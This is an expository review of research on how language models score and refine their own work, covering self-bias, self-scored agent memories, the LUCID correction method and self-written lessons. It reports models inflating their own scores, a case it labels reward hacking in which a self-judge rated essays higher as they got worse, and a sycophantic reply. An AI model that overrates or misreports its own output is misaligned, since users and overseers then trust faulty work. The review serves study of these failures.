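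In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this cycle for up to ten rounds with six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The tasks were translation into English, writing a text that used a long list of given words, and mathematics. The program kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

They measured self-bias with two statistics. The first is the average score inflation over $n$ outputs:

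$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - U_i)$

Here $r_i$ is the model's expected score for output $i$ and $U_i$ is the output's true quality. An average can hide a lopsided pattern, so the second statistic, distance skewness, measures how unevenly the errors $x_i = r_i - U_i$ lie around zero:

$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{A}{B}$

Here $A$ is the average distance between two errors, $|x_i - x_j|$, and $B$ is the average size of their sum, $|x_i + x_j|$. Both averages run over all pairs, including each error paired with itself. The skewness is 0 if the errors are symmetrical and 1 if they all have the same non-zero value. Suppose a model overrates one answer by 8 points and underrates four others by 2 points each. The bias is 0, because the errors cancel, but the skewness is 0.375.

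A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba per model before and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0 (perfect). The student found no measurable improvement, and bias and skewness rose for all three models.

| Model | Bias, first draft | Bias, round 10 | Skewness, first draft | Skewness, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
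| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

One sentence in the study described mice that used to have diabetes but no longer do. GPT-4's translation instead described rats that had developed diabetes after not having it, and both GPT-4 and the human marker scored it −11. GPT-4 then rewrote the translation twice, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but kept the error about diabetes. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4's own score had risen to 0, a perfect mark.

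Fluency and ease of understanding did improve across the Yoruba translations, according to an automatic measure. The cycle also brought real gains where faults were easy to spot. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that used all the required words rose from about 2% at first to about 20% by the fifth round, though the model's own estimate of its progress rose much faster.

Part of the growth in bias comes from the rule for keeping rewrites. Even a judge with purely random errors would overrate some rewrites by chance, and the program would keep those more often. Bias also grew without any rewriting, when a model wrote several translations and picked the one it scored highest. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.75 for a single translation and 20.9 for its highest-scored translation out of 32. Picking the highest score therefore turns random error into bias, whereas averaging repeated scores removes it, as described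 earlier.

### When the judge has read the whole exchange

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested the cycle on 23 human-written college application essays. Over five rounds, one copy of a model edited each essay and another copy judged it. Three human readers then scored each version from 1 to 10 using the judge's rubric, and no reader saw two versions from the same sequence.

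With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human readers' scores, and by the last round the readers thought the essays were getting worse. The judge and the readers agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they disagreed about depth, detail and style. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a score rises while the thing it should measure does not improve. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the readers' scores rose in the later rounds.

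The researchers then had GPT-3.5 score the same essays one at a time, without the editing dialogue. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so something about taking part in the dialogue had evidently raised them. The gap was clear when editor and judge could read the same number of earlier rounds, but it was no longer statistically significant when one could read one round and the other could read three. With 23 essays in each condition, that comparison is only suggestive. A long shared history can't be the whole explanation, because bias also grew in the models that Xu and colleagues tested, which read only the latest draft and critique.

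### The Mirror Loop

Models may also stop changing their answers. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revise their own output ten times in a row. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model worked only from its previous output. In the other half, it also received one outside check at the third round, such as a calculation or a fact.

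DeVilling measured how much each version differed from the last by edit distance, the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other. Without the outside check, edit distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were not settling on correct answers. After the outside check, edit distance rose by 28%.

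DeVilling interprets this as a structural limit on reasoning without new evidence, which is more than the experiment can support. The models were instructed to improve their answer without adding new information, which partly explains why their edits shrank. A writer with a finished text would also make smaller changes. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met the study's main criterion for having levelled off. The 28% rebound measures how much the text changed, not whether the answer improved, and new material was bound to change the text. The flat accuracy is the more useful finding, though it comes only from small models.

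### Do stronger models still have the problem?

Larger and newer models tend to be less biased by their earlier outputs. In 2024, the bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after about five rounds of translation, while that of its smaller versions kept growing. By 2025 and early 2026, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost little accuracy when the prompt contained a wrong solution. Repeated refinement can still make weaker models' answers worse. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refine its own answers, its accuracy fell with each round, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts raised its accuracy.

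Models are better at resisting a bad draft than at improving their own, though. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. A separate model marked each answer against a checklist of about ten items. The tested models could revise their answers up to four times, with no hint of what was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended at 31.3%, 1.8 percentage points above its first attempt, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. Across the commercial reasoning models, scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points.

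Most large models scored above 90% when told which points they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points. The hints came from the same checklist used for scoring, so that figure overstates the models' ability, but it does suggest that they can fix most faults once told about them. Models have more trouble finding the faults themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers without help on AIME 2024 problems, where a model can check its own working, but gained only 0.8 points on the RefineBench problems. *FinLFQA* (2025) reports that revising long answers to financial questions using the model's own feedback lowered quality for every model tested.

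For 2025 models, self-refinement without new information usually did little harm or good. Lee and colleagues measured the quality of the answers but not the models' own scores for them, so their results can't show whether self-scores still rise while quality stays the same, as they did in 2024. The newest models in any of these tests are also about a year old now.

### "Neural howlround"

In April 2025, Drake proposed in *‘Neural howlround’ in large language models* that repeated use of certain outputs strengthens "salience weights" inside a model while it is running, until the model can no longer leave a topic or respond to contrary evidence. Drake named the effect after the howl that results when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

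The evidence is two ChatGPT conversations. Drake had reached the length limit of an earlier conversation about recursion, warp drives and the nature of the self. He exported its text, uploaded it to a ChatGPT project and added an instruction to use the material and "build on" it. He started two new conversations in that project. In the first, ChatGPT did not answer his opening question and continued with warp mechanics from the file. That conversation later began to freeze, and he had to close the browser window and rejoin to get a response. In the second, ChatGPT came to relate almost everything to recursion. When Drake removed the file and the instruction, both conversations recovered immediately.

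Feedback through the context would explain all of this except the freezing, which could have been an ordinary software fault. The project gave the model a long text about recursion and an instruction to continue it, and each reply on the subject added more such text. Drake suspects that ChatGPT sent the instruction again with every message. The immediate recovery is evidence against a change in the model's weights, because deleting a file would not reverse one, but Drake took no measurements inside the model. He also removed the file and the instruction together and ran no comparison conversation without them, so the case can't show which of the two mattered.

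Drake also asked both conversations to describe what had happened to them. One wrote of a "hall of mirrors" and the other of a "mirror maze", and he takes the resemblance as a sign that the same internal failure caused both. But both conversations used the same product and the same source file, and Drake had been trying to pass messages between them. A model can also write such a description from the conversation alone, without access to its own activations. One of the replies called Drake's paper "brilliant", which looks more like sycophancy than self-observation.

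Drake proposes a formula to damp the runaway weight. If $W$ is the strength of the dominant output, from 0 to 1, the correction is

$W_{\text{new}} = W(1-\beta)$

$\beta = \tau_a e^{-\gamma W} + \tau_b\,\phi(W) + \tau_c\log(1+W)$

$\phi(W) = \ln\left(\frac{1}{W} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{W^2}} - 2\right)$

The $\tau$ factors switch the three terms on as $W$ rises, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the first one fades. A positive $\beta$ lowers the weight and a negative one raises it. Drake designed $\phi$ for extreme cases such as $W = 0.995$, where $\phi$ as printed equals $\ln(2/0.995 - 2)$, or about −4.60. With $\gamma$ and all three $\tau$ factors set to 1, $\beta$ is 0.37 − 4.60 + 0.69 = −3.54. The formula was supposed to reduce the weight, but the new weight is 0.995 × 4.54, or about 4.5, which is far outside the range from 0 to 1.

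This happens because $\phi$ turns negative once $W$ passes two thirds. Drake suggests switching this term on at around 0.775, so it has the opposite of its intended effect over the whole range where it is meant to act. Each term has a multiplier that sets its strength, but Drake gives no values for them. Making this term's multiplier less than about a quarter of the other two would avoid the error at 0.995. Drake describes the formula as a theoretical construct that still needs testing in a real system.

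## How do self-assigned scores in memory make errors grow?

A new session starts without the earlier conversation, so an old mistake can return only if a program has saved it. Asadolahi and colleagues studied memories like the lamp agent's, in which each record holds a task, the agent's answer and a score. As before, $U$ is a record's true value and $b$ is its inflation.

Asadolahi and colleagues used the agent design introduced in *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The agent saves each task with its plan and a mark for success or failure, and it reads the most relevant old cases before planning a new task. Memento learned from feedback on whether its tasks had succeeded, but Asadolahi and colleagues replaced that feedback with the model's own judgment of whether it had succeeded.

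### The Echo Gap

Errors can grow in such a memory if the agent overrates its wrong records and reuses the most overrated ones most. Asadolahi and colleagues call this the Echo Gap and define it by two conditions:

$\mathbb{E}[b \mid U=0] > 0$

$\text{Cov}(b, n \mid U=0) > 0$

Two conditions apply only to wrong records, those with $U = 0$. Their average inflation must be positive, and their inflation must tend to rise with $n$, the number of times the agent reuses a record.

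Both conditions are easy to meet. If scores run from 0 to 1, one wrong record with a score above 0 makes the average inflation positive. A wrong record's inflation equals its score, so a program that retrieves high-scoring records more often will almost always produce the link with reuse. The size of the effect is therefore more informative than its presence. To calculate it, the researchers define a record's influence as the probability that the program retrieves it, multiplied by how much the agent then trusts it. Inflation can raise either the probability or the trust.

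### When retrieval favours high scores

Their first theorem compares two memories that hold the same $W$ wrong records and $R$ right ones. Right records score 1 in both memories, while wrong records score 0 in the honest memory and $b$ in the inflated one. The program picks a record with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the stored score and $T$ is a temperature. At a low temperature it nearly always picks a record with the highest score, and at a high temperature the scores hardly affect the choice.

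A wrong record in the honest memory has a weight of $e^0 = 1$ and a right one has a weight of $e^{1/T}$. The share of retrievals that go to wrong records is therefore

$S_{\text{honest}} = \frac{W}{W + R e^{1/T}}$

Inflation raises the weight of each wrong record from 1 to $e^{b/T}$, so the share becomes

$S_{\text{inflated}} = \frac{W e^{b/T}}{W e^{b/T} + R e^{1/T}}$

Dividing the inflated share by the honest one gives the amplification:

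$A_{\text{ret}} = e^{b/T} \cdot \frac{W + R e^{1/T}}{W e^{b/T} + R e^{1/T}}$

The fraction on the right is at most 1, so the amplification can't exceed $e^{b/T}$. It comes close to that limit when wrong records are rare.

Suppose a memory has 20 wrong and 80 right records, with a temperature of 0.5 and an inflation of 0.8. Each right record has a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.39, which makes 591 for all 80. With accurate scores, the wrong records have a total weight of 20, so they account for 20/611 of the retrievals, or 3.3%. With inflated scores, each wrong record has a weight of $e^{1.6}$, or about 4.95, which makes 99 for all 20. They then account for 99/690 of the retrievals, or 14.4%, which is 4.4 times their share with accurate scores.

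The amplification is relative to perfect scores, which no deployed agent has. If the program ignored the scores and picked at random, 20% of its retrievals would go to wrong records, so even the inflated scores are better than none. This holds wherever the theorem applies, because the theorem assumes that no wrong record scores higher than a right one. Ranking by score does worse than ignoring the scores only if wrong records tend to outscore right ones. The amplification is also a poor measure of harm. At a temperature of 0.25, it rises to 22, but the share of retrievals that go to wrong records falls to 10.1%.

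Some real agents do rank by score. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, the agent first collects records that resemble the new task and then ranks them by

$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{similarity} + \lambda\cdot Q$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. After each task, it adjusts the scores of the records it used, according to the result $r$:

$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha(r - Q_{\text{old}})$

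With $\alpha = 0.1$, a record with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.81 after one failure. This correction works because the environment supplies $r$. If the agent graded the result itself and approved it, the same wrong record would rise to 0.91.

### When retrieval ignores the score

If a program retrieves by similarity alone but shows the agent the scores, $A_{\text{ret}} = 1$ and inflation can act only through trust. Let $\tau(Q)$ be the trust it places in a record with score $Q$. Each wrong record has the same chance of retrieval in both memories, and this chance cancels out when one total is divided by the other:

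$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}$

If an agent follows 20% of the retrieved records scored 0 and 60% of those scored 0.8, then a wrong record scored 0.8 instead of 0 is three times as likely to be followed once retrieved. If a higher score also makes a record more likely to be retrieved, the two effects multiply.

The theorem assumes that trust rises with the score, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. Experiments are needed to show whether real models behave this way.

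### Scores in real memory banks

Asadolahi and colleagues first had three models answer factual questions and mark each of their own answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as right, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The researchers did not establish the correct answers the same way for every model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

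They then tried to repair a bank of 300 Haiku records. Haiku had approved 144 of them, but only 15 of those were right. Haiku must therefore have approved at least 45% of its wrong answers in this bank, so the 31% must come from a different set of records. The bank is also an extreme case, because right answers are so scarce that even a moderately lenient scorer would fill the trusted part of the memory with mistakes.

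Scaling down all the scores can't fix the problem when a right record and a wrong record both score 0.9, because any formula that uses only the score will give both the same new score. The researchers confirmed this on a smaller bank of 50 answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Only four answers were right, none of them was among the ten with the highest self-scores, and rescaling left the order unchanged. Right answers in this bank tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones, so ranking by score would have been worse than ignoring the scores.

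### Can another model correct the scores?

Several checkers also re-marked the 300 Haiku records. Each could lower a stored score but not change an answer. Before any correction, the correlation between the stored scores and the truth was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table shows this correlation after each checker's corrections, along with two properties of the checker's own marks.

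| Checker | Correlation of its marks with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's inflation | Stored scores and truth, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again to see if its answers agree | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
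| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that reads retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

A stronger judge from another company helped only a little, and the weakest one made the memory worse. Combining the three GPT models did not help either, because their errors overlapped. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best weighting of their votes, calculated using the correct answers, correlated at only 0.42 with the truth. These figures come from one answering model, Haiku, and one family of outside judges, on questions that Haiku mostly got wrong, so they don't show whether a judge from a different family helps in general.

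The checker that read retrieved evidence lowered the scores of 123 approved records, all of them wrong. That left 21 approved records, 15 of which were right. Lowering 123 scores at random would have removed about 13 of those 15.

### Why a corrector's errors should be independent

Asadolahi and colleagues argue that a useful corrector must give scores that track the truth and make errors that are independent of the original inflation. They call this the Error-Independence Assumption.

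To derive it, they move each stored score part of the way towards the checker's mark $V$:

$Q' = Q - \alpha(Q - V)$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the step, from 0 to 1. The checker's error is $\nu = V - U$, and they split it into a part that follows the original inflation and a part that doesn't:

$\nu = \beta b + \eta$

If $\beta$ is 0, the checker's errors have nothing to do with the inflation. If $\beta$ is 1, it overrates the same records by the same amount, apart from the unrelated error $\eta$. After the correction, the remaining inflation of a record is

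$b' = (1 - \alpha(1-\beta))\,b + \alpha\eta$

and its variance, which measures how unevenly the memory overrates its records, is

$\text{Var}(b') = (1-\alpha(1-\beta))^2\,\text{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\,\text{Var}(\eta)$

Suppose $b$ and $\eta$ both have a variance of 1. The best step removes half of the variance when $\beta = 0$, but only 20% when $\beta = 0.5$. When $\beta = 1$, every step raises the variance, because the checker repeats the inflation and adds its own errors.

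The researchers describe independence as a necessary condition, but under their formula a checker with partly overlapping errors can still help, as the 20% shows. Correction becomes impossible only when $\beta$ reaches 1. The experiment also can't separate the effect of independence from that of accuracy, because none of the checkers was accurate with overlapping errors. The checker with retrieved evidence was by far the most accurate and was nearly independent, while Haiku's repeated answers were independent but inaccurate.

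Agents that judge a claim by how often they have recorded it have the same problem. Five records of a claim are not five pieces of evidence if they all come from the same source. Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tested this in *When Not to Write Memory*, using 120 human-labelled candidate memories from agent runs and project reports. A rule that relied on repetition saved all 120, of which 44% were unsafe to save. Another rule grouped observations that shared a source, prompt or tool, and looked for counterevidence. Only 3% of the memories it saved were unsafe, but it sent 69% of the candidates to a person for review. A third rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to a person, worked about as well and sent 49% for review.

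Filtering answers by agreement can make false records take over a memory faster. In the experiment with a made-up company, Chen and colleagues stored only answers that passed a consistency check. Most of the records were false from the start, so the check favoured false answers, and 99.3% of the store was false by the end with every model. Labelling records by origin made no difference unless the label correlated with the truth.

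### LUCID

Asadolahi and colleagues built a correction method, LUCID, that relies on evidence other than the model's opinion. They tested it on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent must answer by writing a database query in SQL. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query.

For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar past cases, writes a plan and turns it into a query. The same model then marks the query right or wrong, and the program saves the case. Retrieval ignores the marks, but the planner sees them. LUCID adds three steps:

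1. The program runs the query twice, with a limit of 30 seconds each time.
2. It flags the query if it fails, times out or gives different results on the two runs. It also flags an empty result where the question expects an answer, and a query that searches for a name or phrase missing from the question, which the model may have copied from an old case.
3. If the model had approved a flagged query, the program changes the stored mark from right to wrong. It keeps the text of the case, so the planner can still read it as an example of a failure.

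None of these steps uses the reference query or another call to a model. A flag can be mistaken, since a correct query may return nothing or use a code that the question doesn't mention. If correcting a wrong case brings an average gain $g$ and demoting a good one causes an average loss $h$, LUCID helps when the share of flagged cases that are wrong exceeds

$\rho^* = \frac{h}{g+h}$

If a correct flag gains as much as a false flag loses, flagging helps only when more than half of the flagged cases are wrong. In practice 90% were, compared with about 46% of all cases. The method misses many wrong queries, but those keep the same mark they would have had without it.

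The researchers ran the test with two random orderings of the questions. The agent without memory gets the same result in both because the order can't affect it.

| Agent | First ordering | Second ordering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The agent's many false approvals reduced the benefit of its memory but didn't cancel it. Self-graded memory still beat no memory by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions. LUCID added another 2.9 points by changing only the marks on stored cases, so its gain is the best evidence here that agents trust records more when they are marked as right.

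Two runs are few for an agent that learns as it goes, because a lucky early success can affect everything it does later. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated identical runs of two memory methods on web-browsing tasks. The gap between the best and worst of three runs reached about 10 points on a set of 48 tasks and was 2 to 4 points on a set of 466. Results on BIRD should vary less because it is larger, but LUCID gained 1.9 points in one ordering and 3.9 in the other, so the true size of its gain is uncertain.

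### Did errors build up on BIRD?

A comparison of two fixed memories can't show whether errors accumulate, so Asadolahi and colleagues also modelled the whole cycle. Let $p$ be the share of approved records that are wrong. The agent's error rate on new questions is

$e = e_0 + \kappa p$

where $e_0$ is its error rate with clean records and $\kappa$ measures how much wrong records harm it. If the model approves a share $\ell$ of its wrong answers and $s$ of its right ones, the share of newly approved records that are wrong is

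$q = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}$

These new records change $p$, which changes $e$, and so on until $q$ equals $p$. On BIRD the researchers measured $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. If the memory starts with clean records, the model predicts that 28% of the first batch will be wrong ($q = 0.28$). Those records raise the error rate to 43%, which makes 39% of the next batch wrong. The share of wrong records settles at 45%, close to the 42% that the researchers observed. With the other values unchanged, the memory would become entirely wrong only if $\kappa$ reached 0.68, when an agent that reads only approved wrong records gets every question wrong.

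Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that feedback made the memory 1.6 times as corrupt as it would otherwise have been, with 45% of approved records wrong instead of 28%. But the 28% assumes an error rate of 32%, which the agent achieved only when it had retrieved clean records. Without any memory, it got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the model had scored those answers just as leniently, about 43% of the approved records would have been wrong. So the feedback left the memory about as corrupt as it would have been without feedback, though it probably prevented some of the improvement that clean records would have brought.

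Even that harm is hard to measure. The agent's error rate was 32% when all the retrieved records were clean and 61% when all were approved but wrong, and the link held among easy, medium and hard questions. But some databases may be harder for the model, in which case it would both store more wrong records about them and fail more often on new questions. One of the study's checks suggests that this happened to some extent. When the researchers counted the eight most similar records instead of four, $\kappa$ rose from 0.38 to 0.44, although the agent had never seen the extra four, so they can't have caused its mistakes.

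Errors build up much more under other conditions. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a made-up company in 220 runs, and the store ended mostly false in 173 of them, a larger share than in the first batch. Newer models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's store ended mostly false in all 20 of its runs.

### How closely do agents copy retrieved cases?

Wrong records do harm only if the agent follows them. Xiong and colleagues use the term experience-following to describe how an agent's output closely resembles the retrieved output when the two tasks are similar. Their three agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks in network traffic. The researchers compared pieces of code with a plagiarism detector. The driving agent showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

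Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this pattern alone doesn't prove copying. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same cases as before but replaced its own past paths with the correct ones. It immediately did better. When the agent had saved everything, or only what a model judge approved, it fell further behind this error-free version over time. When the researchers used the ground truth to decide what it saved, the gap closed after a slow start. They also added random errors to an initially correct memory, and performance fell sharply within 500 tasks.

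Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deletes a record if the agent's average result is poor after using it in about five tasks. The table shows how often each agent succeeded when a model judge or the ground truth made these decisions. For the health-records agent, the "judge" was a simple self-score: the agent's own signal that it had finished the task.

| Memory rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
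|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Save everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Judge decides what to save | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Judge decides what to save and delete | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Ground truth decides what to save | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Ground truth decides what to save and delete | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Deleting records helped all three agents when the deletions were based on the ground truth. When they were based on the judge's scores, the network agent lost 7.6 points, because incorrect judgments can cause good records to be deleted and bad ones to be kept. A simpler rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved, regardless of their quality. It removed 60% to 85% of the records in most cases, and success rates changed by less than 2 points.

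Some of the deleted records were correct but came from tasks that looked similar to the new one and needed a different solution, so they gave the agent little useful guidance. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. An accurate score for the original answer would not reveal the problem, because it appears only when the agent tries to reuse the record.

### Are true outcomes enough?

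Scores based on real results are much better than self-scores, but they can also mislead. When an agent retrieves several records and succeeds, programs like MemRL credit all of them. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of certain tasks, with or without a useless record. If the search usually retrieves that record alongside a useful one that raises the success rate to 80%, the useless record's score will approach 0.8, and the program will keep retrieving it. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the memory-reward trap. More trials make the estimate of 0.8 more precise, but they don't separate the useless record's contribution from the useful one's.

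Trying out neglected records more often made this worse. More records received feedback, but more useless ones were also present at a success, and task performance fell. Yang and colleagues instead gave each task four slots, two for successes and two for failures, and overwrote old contents as new cases arrived. This shrank the memory by 84%. The method averaged 0.753 across three benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best rival they tested on all three.

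Scores learned from outcomes can still be informative. In *MemQ* (2026), the top-ranked record's score correlated at 0.64 with success on the new task over 480 attempts. The 0.22 for Haiku's self-scores is not directly comparable because it relates a record's score to that record's correctness rather than to later success.

A memory can also lower performance when every score is correct. Ye and colleagues gave their agents the real outcome of each task because they had found a model judge's scores too noisy. Compared with using no memory, ReasoningBank, a method that stores written lessons, improved the agent's performance by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled them.

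## What happens when an agent stores lessons it wrote itself?

The lamp agent saved its answers with inflated scores. Many agents also save conclusions from their work. After a week of damage claims, a support agent might write itself the rule "customers have 30 days to report damage" and read it before every later conversation.

A trajectory is a record of what an agent saw during a run, what it did and what happened next. The record is accurate even if the agent acted badly. A rule, summary or lesson is an inference from one or more trajectories, and it can be wrong even when they are accurate. Lessons are short, so more of them fit into a prompt, and a good one can apply to tasks that look quite different from the original. But to write one, the model has to decide which details of the run mattered, and it often leaves out the conditions under which something worked.

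### How ReasoningBank writes lessons

Several recent studies use ReasoningBank, a method that Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025. After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. If it judges the run a success, the program asks the model for insights from it. Otherwise, the program asks the model to work out why the run failed and to write strategies that would prevent the failure. In both cases the model writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a sentence on when to use it and a few sentences of advice. When a new task arrives, the program retrieves the most relevant items and adds them to the prompt. If the judge wrongly approves a failed run, the program therefore asks the model for insights as if the run had succeeded.

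Stored lessons can help an agent. Ye and colleagues cite the original ReasoningBank result, in which the method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that saves step-by-step procedures from successful runs, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 32.7% to 36.3% on a slightly larger set.

The gains shrank when Ye and colleagues used a stronger starting agent. GPT-5-mini without memory solved 55.3% of the tasks in the ReasoningBank comparison, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved with ReasoningBank. With ReasoningBank, GPT-5-mini's success rate was 1.5 points higher on the full WebArena set, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and only 0.7 and 1.4 points higher on two other benchmarks. Agent Workflow Memory slightly lowered the success rate on all three benchmarks.

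### Lessons from misread failures

Unlike Ye and colleagues, who told the memory writer whether each task had really succeeded, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withheld that information in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. Their agents started with an empty memory and learned only from failed runs, without knowing that all of those runs had failed. The researchers then read the lessons and traced each one to the run it came from.

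For Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, they found these errors:

| Error | Share of reviewed memory updates |
|---|---|
| Treating an action that contributed to the failure as good practice | 41.3% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | 46.5% |
| Dropping a condition or overstating certainty | 32.6% |
| Giving advice likely to cause further failures | 35.5% |

One update can contain several of these errors. In one case, the agent turned the observation that it must go back before starting a new search into a rule to always go back from a results page. GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer errors, with rates between 21% and 31% for each kind on ALFWorld, but it used a different method that edits the program around the model instead of a list of lessons.

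The lessons often helped an agent solve the task that had produced them but seldom helped with new ones. Even after the researchers checked the lessons by hand and kept only the correct ones, success on new tasks ended at or below the no-memory level in four of five comparisons. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Lessons from successful runs carried over better to new tasks. The test was deliberately harsh, because each model practised only on tasks it had already failed three times, whereas most agents would have some successes to learn from.

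### Early luck and the order of tasks

In Ye and colleagues' repeated runs, adding a memory increased the spread of the results in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but the spread should increase if early luck affects which lessons an agent saves.

One of their examples is a complete self-reinforcing loop. The agent had to find the distance between two places, but the map website sometimes failed to load. When it did, the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the formula as a strategy. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved the formula and used it on later tasks. The memory writer had the true result of every task, but it still saved a bad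 method because a lucky answer was marked correct.

The order of the tasks matters too. In WebArena's usual order, the success rate of an agent without memory starts at about 75% and falls below 40% after the first 150 tasks, so a memory fills up with lessons from easy successes before the agent reaches the hard tasks. This probably partly explains why ReasoningBank helped in that order and hurt when the researchers shuffled the tasks. But ReasoningBank still helped in two shuffled orders of VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images, reaching 56.0% and 56.4% compared with 54.9% without memory. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a smaller effect on ALFWorld, where task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the model's random sampling contributed 1.1.

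Some of the bad lessons came from missing information. ReasoningBank's instruction for writing lessons did not mention that the agent could only use a browser, so the model kept recommending programming interfaces the agent could not use. Ye and colleagues gave the memory writer the scoring criteria and any error messages from the website, and warned it against unavailable actions. In one shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent achieved without memory.

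### How a deleted rule can come back

An operator who finds a bad lesson can delete it, but the runs that it influenced may still be in the store. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how the error could return from there. In the lamp shop, which accepts damage reports for only 7 days, it might happen like this:

1. The agent writes a rule that customers have 30 days to report damage.
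2. A customer reports a broken bowl after 20 days. The agent reads its rule and sends a replacement.
3. The program stores the run, which contains a 20-day-old claim, a replacement and a grateful customer.
4. An operator notices the rule and deletes it, but keeps the run.
5. The agent later looks through its stored runs for new lessons. It finds that it has replaced goods after 20 days and writes a rule that late claims are acceptable.

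The agent could write the new rule without seeing the old one. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, to distinguish it from the simpler case in which an agent keeps retrieving the same faulty rule.

They split the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the runs behind a new rule include one made with a faulty rule in the prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the new rule is then faulty as well, and $\eta$ the probability that the program saves it. The probability that one attempt at writing a rule adds a faulty descendant to the store is

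$P = q\,\alpha\,\eta$

If the three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is 10%. Deleting the original rule stops it from influencing further runs, but $q$ stays above zero while the program still draws lessons from the old runs. The operator could also remove those runs, which lowers $q$, or check new rules before saving them, which lowers $\eta$. The formula follows from the definitions and does not predict that errors will multiply.

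When a model rewrites a summary at every step, it can reinforce its own errors more directly, because each version is based on the last. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims through such a run and found that wrong ones survived even after the agent had made observations that should have corrected them. They did this for only one run, so the finding shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

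### Keeping the runs and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the program stores runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it retrieves similar runs and either shows them to the agent or has a model write fresh guidance from them. The guidance can describe useful actions, set out a plan or list mistakes to avoid. The program deletes this guidance after the task.

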